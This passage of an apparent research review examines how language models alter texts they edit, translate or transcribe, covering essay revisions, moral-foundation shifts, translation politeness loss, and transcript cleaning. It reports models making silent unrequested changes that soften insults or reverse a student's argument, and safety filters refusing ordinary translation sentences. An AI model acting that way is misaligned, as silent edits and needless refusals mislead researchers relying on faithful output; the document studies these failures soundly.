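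Abdulhai and colleagues tried five kinds of revision, including one they describe as "minimal edits" that make only necessary corrections. In these revisions, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the first drafts had, while the students typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. The models also changed the vocabulary more. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and the models' averages were around 0.6.

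The "minimal" instruction, given in the appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." It limits the essay's length but does not ask the model to limit its changes. The results are therefore good evidence of what happens when someone asks for a rewrite, but hardly any evidence of what models do when told to make as few changes as possible.

The "grammar" instruction, "Revise this essay for grammar", is much closer to copy-editing, but the models also received experts' comments on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice. A model that added evidence may have been doing what an expert had asked for, in which case the change was not silent in the sense of being unrequested. When Abdulhai and colleagues ran the models without the comments, the average change in meaning under the grammar instruction was only about 0.01 for all three models in one of their embedding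 comparisons, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for gpt-5-mini and Gemini with the comments. The "minimal" instruction showed no comparable drop, as one would expect if the word "rewrite" caused the changes there. Much of the apparent disobedience under the grammar instruction thus seems to come from conflicting instructions.

Individual edits are still worth reading because averages can hide them. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. This reverses the student's reason and makes the argument incoherent. No norm favours incoherent arguments, so it is best to count this as an error. The edit also deleted "perhaps", which made the student sound more certain.

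Another student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence word for word in the second draft. gpt-5-mini's grammar edit made the cars only "likely" to be a hindrance, restricted this to "the near term" and added a recommendation for further testing. Its "minimal" edit replaced the conclusion with a statement that the cars present "serious trade-offs". Both edits also changed "is cool" to "sounds appealing" in the student's opening remark about not having to pay attention at the wheel. None of these changes corrects grammar, and a researcher using the edited texts to study how strongly people oppose the technology would record a weaker opinion than the student expressed in both drafts.

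Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits push essays towards supporting self-driving cars. Their embedding plots show the models moving the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions move in different directions. But the essays cover only one topic, so the common direction could reflect more support for the cars, a more formal style or both, and the evidence for more support comes mainly from selected passages. Students revising their own work are also a strict baseline, since people naturally preserve their own voice. A professional copy-editor working on somebody else's essay would be a closer comparison.

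In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who let the model write much of the essay, neutral essays were 69% more common than among people without access. The experiment tested drafting rather than editing, and participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those without a firm view may have relied on it more. Still, the result is closer to gpt-5-mini's hedging of the sceptical essay than to the edits of Twitter posts, which often made an opinion more emphatic. Models' effects on the strength of opinions seem to vary, perhaps with the kind of text, and essays may become more balanced while social media posts become more enthusiastic.

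### Moral language

A text can still condemn somebody after its insults are removed. "They are crooks" and "They do not treat people honestly" differ in tone, but both accuse someone of cheating. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) measures the moral content of 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and news texts before and after editing by 12 open models. It uses moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

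The models had to revise, rewrite or continue each text. The prompt also told them not to report or comment on their changes, so any unrequested edit was bound to be silent. A trained classifier then gave each text a score between 0 and 1 for each of the five foundations. Greco and colleagues compared the scores before and after editing in two ways. The first measures the change in overall moral intensity. It is the average, over the five foundations, of φ(after) − φ(before), where

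φ(s) = s + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5)))

The second term of φ adds weight when a score crosses 0.5, the threshold for treating a foundation as present. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as 0.43 instead of 0.2. The five foundations form ten pairs, and the other measure is the share of those pairs whose order reverses.

When the models revised or rewrote texts, overall moral intensity barely changed, with average shifts between −0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The order of the moral foundations changed more. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of the pairs of foundations switched order after revision and 12% to 25% after rewriting. A tweet mainly about harm might become mainly about unfairness, and a study of which moral concerns people raise would misclassify it even though it sounds just as moral as before.

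The averages make it hard to judge how often this happens. The ranking measure counts a swap between two nearly absent foundations, with scores of 0.02 and 0.03, as much as a swap at the top, even though readers might not notice it. The intensity measure can understate change because rises in some texts cancel falls in others. Greco and colleagues also restricted the sample to texts on which the classifier had agreed perfectly with the human annotators. This makes the starting scores more trustworthy but leaves out most of the texts with moral content, probably including many of the subtle ones.

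Stable moral intensity is compatible with the linguists' finding that slurs disappear from paraphrases. Ferrara and colleagues measured the offensiveness of sentences chosen for their offensive expressions, whereas Greco and colleagues measured which moral concerns ordinary posts and news raised. A model's rewriting may therefore do less harm to research on moral arguments than to research on verbal aggression.

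### Preference tuning, training data or vague instructions

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to alignment, the training meant to make a model behave acceptably, much of which is preference tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest more cautiously that tuning a model to please people in general could make it write whatever most people find convincing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tests them, because both used only tuned models. Ferrara and colleagues used one for all the paraphrasing, and the essay experiment used three.

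Greco and colleagues come somewhat closer to a test, since four of their 12 models were "abliterated", meaning altered to disable the mechanism behind refusals. If that mechanism also caused silent edits, the altered models should preserve texts better. In revision, the altered version of Qwen2.5 7B reversed the order of fewer pairs of moral foundations than the ordinary one (8% against 11%), but the altered Llama 3.1 8B reversed more (15% against 11%). Disabling refusals thus had no consistent effect on the order of moral concerns. This does not show that preference tuning has no effect, because abliteration leaves most of what a model learned in tuning untouched. The experiment also did not measure changes to insults, where a link with refusals would be most likely.

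Either training data or tuning could explain why models from different companies err in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that the models learned from largely overlapping internet text. Developers also tune their models towards similar ideals of a helpful and courteous assistant, so the shared direction of the errors does not favour either explanation.

The evidence is best for the effect of instructions, because several experiments varied them while keeping the model fixed. Removing the experts' comments made grammar edits much smaller. Telling Gemma 3 12B that it was conservative weakened or reversed some of its biases. When Greco and colleagues asked the models to emphasise any moral content while revising, the change in intensity rose from almost nothing to between 0.18 and 0.85. Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature of the social network X in which the model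 Grok explains users' posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. One of X's four guidelines for the model was to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary, and without that guideline the difference was no longer statistically significant.

However, a vague instruction cannot fully explain the flips. "Improve the following post" leaves a model free to change the text but does not favour feminism over its opponents. If the instruction were the only cause, flips would be about as common in one direction as in the other. The imbalance must have another cause, most likely what the model learned in pre-training or tuning, or the kinds of text it tends to misread.

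Base models follow instructions poorly, so a direct test of preference tuning could use the intermediate versions that some developers publish, which have been trained to follow instructions but not yet preference-tuned. The intermediate and final versions would edit the same posts, and people would rate the results. None of the four studies makes this comparison, and Anand and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on free continuation.

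Most of the models in these experiments are also small or date from 2024 and 2025. The main exception is gpt-5.6-luna, which had lower flip rates on most topics. This would make sense if many of the older models' flips were misreadings, such as missed sarcasm, that a more capable model avoids. But its flips still lean in one direction. When it turned arguments against gun control into posts, 21% came out in favour, while fewer than 1% of the arguments in favour came out against.

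## Translated survey answers and social media posts

A softened insult is harder to notice in a translation than in a copy-edit, because translation changes every word. Survey organisations faced this problem before they had language models, and some avoided it by leaving the answers untranslated.

### Translating answers or coding them in the original language

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people in 17 societies where they find meaning in life. It received nearly 19,000 answers in 12 languages, including more than 11,000 not in English. Pew's *The pros and cons of using professional translators vs. Google Translate* describes the three options it considered for coding them. A translation firm could translate every answer into English, which would let Pew's researchers code all of them but would take a lot of time and money. Google Translate could do the same quickly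 and for free, but might make errors in personal and often subtle answers. The third option was for the firm's translators to read each answer in its original language and assign the codes themselves.

Pew chose the last option. It cost about a quarter as much as full translation and was fairly quick, and the translators' knowledge of each culture helped them catch nuances. But Pew's researchers could not check codes for answers they couldn't read, so they had the firm translate a random 10% of the answers in each country and language. They made sure the translators' coding was similar to their own before the rest of the coding began.

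Pew later ran the same 10% through Google Translate to see whether it would have been good enough. It used the codes its researchers had given the professional translations as the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement with the benchmark was 0.67 when the researchers coded Google's translations and 0.70 when the translators coded the originals. This comparison somewhat favors Google Translate because the same team coded both sets of English texts, whereas the translators could also differ from the benchmark by reading the codebook differently.

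Google Translate did much worse in Greek and Korean. Agreement was 0.58 for Greek, compared with 0.76 for the translators, and 0.66 for Korean, compared with 0.83. Many of Google's translations also read "none", which could mean that nothing gave the person's life meaning or that the person had declined to answer. Agreement on which respondents had given no answer was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for the translators. No norm explains these errors. The codes recorded topics, so the test could not show whether an angry answer still sounded angry.

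Newer projects combine coding in the original language with a model. In *Using Multilingual Language Technology to Classify Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Dahlberg, Dürlich and colleagues (2026) studied what people in ten countries associate with democracy. Native speakers coded 1,000 respondents' answers in each of five languages, marking passages about governance, values or outcomes. The team then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that assigns labels but does not generate text, to code the remaining answers in all nine languages of the survey. The team translated none of the answers, so translation could not have softened them.

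The labels can still be wrong, and more often in some languages than in others. To estimate accuracy in languages without human codings, Dahlberg and colleagues left one of the five languages out of training at a time. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 100 if a model makes no mistakes and falls when it misses passages or labels too many. The score was 72 for Hungarian and 59 for Polish. Even after training on Russian codings, the model overestimated the share of Russian text about outcomes by 15 percentage points. Such errors can create false differences between countries, but a team can correct them later because the source text is intact.

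Political scientists often translate everything into one language instead, as Dzialets and colleagues did with their survey of programmers. Licht, Sczepanski and colleagues (2024), in *No More Cost in Translation*, describe machine translation as an indispensable tool in their field and review several favourable tests. In their own test, they compared expert translations of European Parliament speeches with translations by Google and by a free program. Word counts from the machine and expert versions had an average similarity of 0.92 on a scale up to 1, and topic models sorted the speeches into similar topics.

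This is good evidence for studies of what politicians talk about, but it hardly applies to the tenant survey. The researchers removed speeches of fewer than 50 words, and the tenant's answer has about 20. Replacing "crooks" with "unhelpful people" would barely change the word counts of a long speech, but it removes most of the hostility from a short answer.

### Translating questions and translating answers

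Most research on survey translation is about questionnaires. A translated question has to work in its new country, so the translator may adapt it to local usage, and the team can test and revise it before the survey starts. An answer, by contrast, is evidence of what one person said. A translator who improves it damages that evidence, and researchers usually can't ask the person again.

In *Translating answers to open-ended questions in a multilingual survey context*, Dorer (2021) recommends "documentary" translation, which records the message as the respondent gave it, over "instrumental" translation, which adapts it to the habits of the new audience. The translators in her study were told to keep vagueness and inconsistencies, not to improve the wording, and to comment where a translation alone could not convey the meaning. A language model told to return only the translation cannot add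 such comments.

Dorer's material came from a 2011 web survey in which people in Canada, the US and Spain wrote what they associated with the political terms "left" and "right". Bilingual coders sorted the original answers into more than 250 categories. Separately, a professional translator and a translation student translated the answers into German, and a German coder sorted the translations. Of 9,686 codings, 416 differed between the original and translated answers. Dorer traced 95 of these, about 1% of all codings, to the translation.

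Of the 95, 76 were ordinary errors, such as the Spanish for "negation of rights" becoming "negotiation of rights". Another 15 came from correct translations that shifted the meaning slightly. For example, "affirmative action" became the German for "support of minorities", so the German coder filed it under minorities, while the English-language coder had chosen equality.

In the remaining four cases, the translator turned an incoherent answer into a coherent one. For example, an American wrote about the right, "I think most at least uses common since when it comes to ideas". The English-language coder found this uncodable. The German version had correct grammar and "common sense" in place of "common since". The translator had added a comment that the statement was unclear, so the edit was not entirely silent, but the German coder still classed the answer as progressive.

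Dorer counted a translation problem only if it changed a code. A German version that turned "crooks" into "dishonest people" would probably have received the same code and not been counted, so the 1% is weak evidence about tone. She writes that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically analysed translated answers for errors before. Direct studies are still few. Dorer's and Pew's both deal mainly with topics, and neither tests a general-purpose language model. The evidence on tone comes from other kinds of text, mostly online discussions and social media posts.

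### Politeness before and after translation

In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), Havaldar, Stein and colleagues tested whether six translation systems preserve politeness, formality and intimacy. For politeness, they used messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, which native speakers had rated. On a scale from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite), "This has already been debated to death" scored 0.024, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scored 0.465.

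For each language, they trained a separate program on these ratings to predict the score of any text. This lets a translation into Japanese count as polite only if it is polite by Japanese standards. Their style-alignment score is the correlation between the predicted scores of the source texts and those of their translations:

A = r(C₁(x), C₂(T(x)))

Here x is a source text, T(x) is its translation, and C₁ and C₂ are the scoring programs for the two languages. A score of 1 means the translations keep the source texts' order and relative distances in politeness, and 0 means the two sets of scores have no linear relationship.

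Google Translate did best, with an average of 0.58 across languages and styles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 11B were close behind, while Gemma 7B and the translation model NLLB did considerably worse. Alignment was lowest for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

Error in the scoring programs explains part of the shortfall. Their typical error for politeness was 0.157, not much less than the standard deviation of politeness among native texts (0.20 to 0.23), so even a perfect translation would fall short of 1.

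The correlation can also stay high when translation changes how polite the messages are. Suppose three messages have politeness scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their translations score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The correlation is 1, although the rudest message has become nearly neutral. Adding 0.2 to every score would not lower the correlation either. A team that wants to know how hostile its respondents are, not just rank them, also has to compare the averages and the spread.

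### The loss of extremes

Havaldar and colleagues compared how much politeness varied among messages written by native speakers of a language and among messages translated into it from English. The table gives the standard deviations.

| Language | Native messages | Translated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The translations clustered around the middle of the scale. Scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 occurred among the native messages but were rare among the translations. If the tenant survey's very hostile answers became milder and its very friendly ones cooler in the same way, the mean might not move, but a count of tenants with extreme views would be far too low.

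However, Spanish-speaking editors wrote the messages described in one column and English-speaking editors wrote those in the other, so the English messages may have varied less in the first place. Programs that predict ratings also tend to avoid extreme scores, particularly on texts unlike those they learned from. If the native figures came from human ratings and the others from a program, that tendency alone would narrow the spread of the translations' scores.

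A second comparison avoids most of these problems. When GPT-4 translated the English messages with a plain instruction, the standard deviations of the scores were 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10. With a method designed to preserve style, they rose to 0.18, 0.13 and 0.15. The source messages and scoring programs were the same, so the plain translations' scores varied less than they had to. It remains uncertain how much of the original spread the plain translations lost.

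Standard quality checks would not have revealed the loss, because a translation can score high on quality and still turn a rude message into a neutral one. Havaldar and colleagues also scored the translations with GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate quality, and CometKiwi, a program trained to predict human quality ratings. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.65 or more for every system, but their correlations with style alignment were negative or not statistically significant.

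### Asking for the style to be preserved

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to keep the tone. In a detailed prompt, Havaldar and colleagues explained how literal translation can distort style and told the model to preserve it. They compared this prompt with a plain request and with their own method, RASTA, which shows the model examples of native writing.

RASTA chooses the examples using embeddings. For each level of a style, such as "slightly rude", it averages the embeddings of native texts in the target language and, separately, of texts translated into that language. The difference between the averages shows in which direction translations deviate from native writing at that level:

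v = average(native) − average(translated)

The program adds v to the embedding of the text to be translated, finds the five native texts closest to the result, and puts them in the prompt as examples. The table gives GPT-4's style alignment. It shows translations into English separately because many research teams translate answers into English.

| Style and target language | Plain request | "Preserve style" prompt | RASTA |
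|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, all languages | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Politeness, into English | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy, all languages | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Intimacy, into English | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Formality, all languages | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Formality, into English | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

On average, the prompt helped with all three styles. Its largest gain in politeness was for translations into Japanese, from 0.39 to 0.55. For translations into English, it improved only formality, so adding "preserve the tone" to the instructions may not preserve rudeness.

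RASTA did better in nearly every case. Eighteen bilingual raters also compared its translations with those from the "preserve style" prompt. They said RASTA's kept the style better 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality, a moderate advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The method needs texts with style ratings in both languages, which few survey teams have.

All the systems in this experiment are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models follow detailed instructions much better, so the numbers are a poor guide to how today's models translate. It is still worth testing whether current models narrow the scale and whether the quality measures fail to detect it.

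### Moral content in 50,000 Polish translations

A newer study, *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), reports a much better result. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, at a cost of about $200. Human annotators had already labelled the English posts with the five moral foundations, such as care and fairness. Skórski wanted training data for Polish classifiers, because no labelled collection existed in any Slavic language.

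Skórski instructed the model to "preserve tone exactly", including slang, vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression, and to translate swear words into natural Polish ones. His prompt included suggested equivalents, such as "kurwa", a strong swear word, for "wtf". He revised the prompt repeatedly after inspecting samples of about 200 posts from each of the ten collections in the data.

To test whether the translations kept the moral content, Skórski trained one classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish translations, both with the labels that annotators had given the English posts. He compared the classifiers by AUROC. For the care foundation, this is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random post labelled as about care than to a random post without that label. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly.

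For care in the Reddit posts, AUROC was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. When each platform's posts were combined, the largest gap was for authority on Twitter, where AUROC fell from 0.837 in English to 0.818 in Polish. Typical gaps were between 0.01 and 0.02, so the Polish classifier got one or two more pairs wrong in every hundred. The gap was larger in some collections, reaching 0.047 for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter".

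This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to find posts about fairness in a translated collection. It also fits Greco and colleagues' finding that overall moral intensity hardly changed when models revised English texts. Researchers who want to measure hostility need other things from a translation.

### What a retrained classifier can't detect

A classifier trained on translations adapts to the translator's changes. Suppose English posts condemning police violence call officers "murderers", and the Polish translations all say "people who harm others". The Polish classifier would learn that the milder phrase signals a concern about harm. It could then identify these posts as reliably as the English classifier, with the same AUROC, even though the translation had weakened every accusation.

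Another reason AUROC would miss a uniform change is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering them all by the same amount has no effect. Equal performance therefore shows only that the translations still contain enough information to tell the categories apart. To detect softening, researchers would have to judge both versions by the same standard, for example by having bilingual readers rate the strength of each insult in English and in Polish.

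The test was weakest on the vulgar posts, where this matters most. One of the ten collections came from a hate speech dataset. On its English tweets, the main classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.60, barely better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose in translation. A more powerful classifier reached about 0.68 for fairness, with a gap of only 0.006 between the languages. This result is more informative, but it still concerns recognising fairness, not the strength of abuse.

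Skórski also checked about 200 translations per collection for tone, slang, formatting and names. Claude Sonnet judged them, with some human validation, and found no problems in 94.6%. Another 3.9% had minor faults, which included softened tone, inconsistent slang and formatting glitches. The paper gives no separate rate for softened tone. Classing it as minor makes sense for a project about moral categories but not for one about hostility.

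The same model family thus translated the texts and judged the translations. If Claude tends to treat a milder phrase as equivalent to the original, it may choose that phrase when translating and approve it when judging. Several of the small models that rated paraphrases for Ferrara and colleagues missed softening even without this overlap.

Some translations were cruder than the original. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong for "sleeping with her" to break up a couple, and the Polish version used a much cruder verb. Skórski lists this as an unprompted escalation. The instructions may have encouraged such changes. The example translation in the Twitter prompt turned "smh" ("shaking my head") into "kurwa", even though the instructions in the same prompt were to leave that abbreviation alone. A model instructed to keep vulgarity can therefore add some, and a team that checks only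 for softening would miss it.

### Emotions and sentiment words

A uniform shift is easier to detect if the classifier stays the same. Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained classifiers to recognise 22 emotions in English Reddit comments and then left them unchanged. Three small language models, EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, translated 7,386 other comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back into English. The loss is the difference in the classifier's F1 score:

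loss = F1(original comments) − average F1(comments after the round trip)

Averaged over the five languages, losses were between 2.9 and 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the translation model, the prompt and the classifier. Most of the recognisable emotions were thus still recognisable after two translations by models small enough to run on one graphics card. The result does not measure how strong they remained, because an answer can still count as angry when its anger is weaker. The second translation may also have restored something that the first one lost.

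Asking the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity changed the wording of 27.5% to 71% of the comments but made little difference to how well the translations conveyed the emotions. With the most favourable classifier, EuroLLM's loss fell from 2.95 to 2.89 points, while Gemma's rose from 3.64 to 4.31.

Fiction contains stronger emotions than most survey answers. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) examined Italian translations of passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. The study used a list of emotional words to pick the 20 most intense sentences in a published human translation. GPT-3.5 came close to the human translation's intensity in five of these sentences, and GPT-4 and Mistral each did so in six. The paper gives these rates as 38% and 46%, which would fit a total of 13 sentences instead of 20, so the exact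 rate is uncertain.

Regression to the mean makes these numbers look worse than they are. Castaldo and colleagues selected sentences for being intense in one translation, so almost any other translation would tend to make those sentences milder. A second human translator might also have missed many of the 20. Without a second human translation for comparison, the result is weak evidence that language models in particular lose emotional peaks.

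In their second experiment, a small language model and NLLB translated about a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English. Both tended to use more emotional words than the source contained, rather than softening it. The two systems' translations differed most in highly emotional passages, so the choice of system matters most for the answers that a study of hostility depends on.

Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, offer a possible explanation for why translation makes some texts more emotional and others less. They counted sentiment words in the Russian president's press conferences at international summits and in the official and Google translations into English. The Russian texts contained fewer emotional words than is usual in Russian, but both translations contained about as many as is usual in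 English. A translator who drifts towards typical usage makes a restrained text more emotional and an unusually emotional one less so.

The human translators also used a wider range of sentiment words than Google Translate, which repeated the most common ones, in both the press conferences and three classic Russian novels. In the novels, this difference was statistically significant only for epistemic words, which express belief or certainty. The human and machine translations had very similar embeddings, so comparing embeddings did not reveal the machine translations' narrower vocabulary.

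Translation could hide differences in certainty between answers to a survey about trust. German speakers can hedge with "wohl", "vermutlich" or "wahrscheinlich", which differ in tone and in how sure they sound. If a model translates all three as "probably", each translation is acceptable on its own, but coders can no longer tell the degrees of certainty apart.

### Preference tuning or a pull towards common wording

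A system can lose a text's rudeness by translating badly or by choosing the most common wording, even if it was never trained to be courteous. NLLB, which learned from pairs of translated sentences rather than from raters' preferences, preserved style worse than GPT-4 in the tests by Havaldar and colleagues.

Preference tuning may still add to the effect in chat models, but neither these experiments nor those on paraphrasing and editing compare a model before and after tuning. The two causes need different remedies, because better recognition of slang would help a model that misses an insult but not one that recognises it and produces a polite version anyway.

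### Sentences that a filter blocks in one language only

Developers also put safety filters on their models, and these can block a translation entirely. For *MultiSlav* (2025), Kot, Koszowski and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 translate 997 ordinary test sentences in March 2024 between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, in all 20 directions. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 109 cases (0.55%) and PaLM-2 in 23 (0.12%). Kot and colleagues read all the untranslated sentences and found that they touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, killing, drugs or explosives. Google Translate did not skip any.

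Whether the filter blocked a sentence could depend on the target language. It allowed the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to be translated into Polish but not into Czech. Survey teams usually translate from several languages into one. If filters are equally inconsistent across source languages, an answer about violence could disappear from the Turkish data while a similar one stayed in the German data.

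Although a blocked answer is not a silent edit, it becomes a problem when analysis software automatically drops empty answers, because the missing ones are likely to be about violence, drugs or sex. The 2024 rates are weak evidence about current systems, but such failures still occur. Skórski's list of serious errors by Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes unwarranted refusals, which belong to a category that made up 1.5% of the translations he checked.

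## Cleaned interview and speech transcripts

An interview begins as sound, and someone has to decide which sounds to write down. A transcript may therefore have lost part of what the speaker said before any model cleans it.

### Verbatim and intended transcripts

A verbatim transcript contains everything the speaker said, including fillers such as "uh", repeated words and unfinished words. An intended transcript contains only the fluent sentence the speaker was trying to say. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) note that intended transcripts are easier to read and process further, while verbatim ones preserve information that clinicians and linguists need.

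People with cognitive impairments often hesitate and struggle to find words, so *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025) used a speech recogniser that writes down "um" and "uh". *Reading between the Lines* (2026), which assesses dementia and depression from clinical interviews, adds the length of each pause to the transcript. Researchers who study language learners need to see learners' mistakes, so *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) kept non-standard forms in its transcripts. A long "um" before "I trust them" may give an interviewer a reason to ask a follow-up question.

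Many speech recognisers drop fillers before the text reaches a language model. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) attributes this to training data that consist mostly of edited, fluent speech.

Deleting "uh" takes no judgement, but cleaning up other stumbles does. Wróblewska (2024), in *Investigating large language models for their competence in extracting grammatically sound sentences*, distinguishes fillers from self-corrections, such as "I received... we received a message", and from restarts, where the speaker abandons one sentence and begins another. Whoever cleans up the self-correction has to recognise which version the speaker settled on, because the two versions differ on who received the message.

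Wróblewska asked five models to extract the well-formed sentences from 101 transcribed Polish phone calls. GPT-4, the best of them, kept 97% of the tokens it should have kept and removed 69% of those it should have removed. Its output had 93.5 characters per turn, compared with 93.4 in the human-annotated version, because it lost roughly 2,300 wanted tokens and left in roughly 2,400 unwanted ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B lost about half of the wanted text. All five models are old, but anyone who checks a cleaned transcript by its length could miss errors that cancel out in this way.

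### What "clean" can mean

Researchers use the word "clean" for different operations. Pfisterer and colleagues used it to mean removing speaker labels and procedural notes from parliamentary records. The cleaning prompt in *Lost in Speech* (2026) requires lower-case text without punctuation and rules out paraphrasing. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of cognitive impairment, removes fillers and word fragments but keeps repeated words "because they were spoken". The interviewers in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) deleted a filler only if it stood alone on a line. Those in *What does it mean to think like a physicist?* (2026) removed "like", "kind of", "you know" and repetitive phrases that they thought added no meaning.

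Suppose one of the tenants from the housing survey says in an interview, "Um, we tru-, we kind of, kind of trust them, you know." The four rules that concern wording or format would give these results:

| Rule | Cleaned sentence |
|---|---|
| *Lost in Speech* | um we tru we kind of kind of trust them you know |
| *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* | We, we kind of, kind of trust them, you know. |
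| *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* | Um, we tru-, we kind of, kind of trust them, you know. |
| *What does it mean to think like a physicist?* | We trust them. |

The last version is the easiest to read and the only one in which the trust is unqualified. A careful person might have kept "kind of" here, but the rule permits cutting it. That rule comes from researchers who cleaned their transcripts themselves, so removing hedges is not unique to models.

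An instruction to "clean this transcript" does not specify which rule to follow. Some software allows finer control, such as the recogniser described in *Reverb* (2024), which has a setting between 0 and 1, so that "and and if you if you try" can lose one repetition, both or neither. How well a model removes fillers is also a poor guide to how well it makes larger cuts. In *RoughCut-Bench* (2026), which tests models on editing recorded speech, Seed-2.0-Lite was the best at removing short fillers but the worst at removing low-value passages, where GPT-5.4 was the best.

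Cleaning can happen during transcription. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser with an option to remove fillers and apply the speaker's self-corrections. The polished output scored 3.44 for faithfulness, slightly below the raw transcript's 3.51. But a team that uses this option has no raw transcript to compare with the polished one unless it transcribes the recording again with the option off.

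### Repaired, damaged and inserted words

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It is the whole-word equivalent of the character error rate and also needs a reference transcript.

Word error rate (WER) depends on the style of the reference transcript as well as on accuracy. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and intended references for the same recorded meetings. The two contained the same content words but differed by a WER of 12.1%. For Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, about 60% of the WER on these meetings came from differences in style rather than lost content.

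WER also conceals damage when a language model corrects a recogniser's output, because the words it repairs can offset the words it breaks. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate the two:

WER before − WER after = (REP − DAM + INS_before − INS_after) / W

REP is the number of reference words that were wrong before the correction and right after it, and DAM is the number that were right before and wrong after. INS_before and INS_after count extra words that nobody said, and W is the number of words in the reference. An invented ten-word sentence shows how this works:

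| Version | Text | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The officers are crooks and they never answer my letters | |
| Recogniser | The offices are crooks and they they never answer my ladders | 30% |
| Corrected by a model | The offices are closed and they never answer my letters | 20% |

The model corrected "letters", wrongly changed "crooks" and removed the extra "they", so WER improves by (1 − 1 + 1 − 0) / 10, or 10 percentage points. The correction is a success by this measure, although it removed the only insult. The model may have been making sense of the recogniser's first mistake, since offices can be closed but can't be crooks. That would explain the change without a preference for politeness.

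The equation misses edits that replace one wrong word with another. In a medical recording, Whisper transcribed oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol". The correction made without the audio changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller, but the number of errors stayed the same.

### Correction with and without the audio

Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested how much a model damages a transcript when it corrects the text without the audio. Their main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts both text and audio. It transcribed each recording and then corrected its own draft, once from the text alone and once with the audio. It also corrected the output of a separate speech recogniser in both ways. The recordings were Russian scientific sentences read by a synthetic voice (2,260 usable clips), Russian audiobooks (270) and English medical dictation (284).

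The break-rate is the share of transcripts that were entirely right before the correction and contained at least one error after it.

| Recordings | Own draft, without audio | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's output, without audio | Recogniser's output, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
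| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In one medical draft, Gemini had correctly written "loss of hair". When it revised the draft without the audio, it changed this to "loss of hearing", but with the audio it left the phrase unchanged. Both phrases are plausible in a medical record, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the change.

The overall word error rate (WER) did not reveal this. Correcting the medical drafts without the audio lowered WER by 0.88 points, a change indistinguishable from zero, but introduced errors into about one in eight of the transcripts that had been correct.

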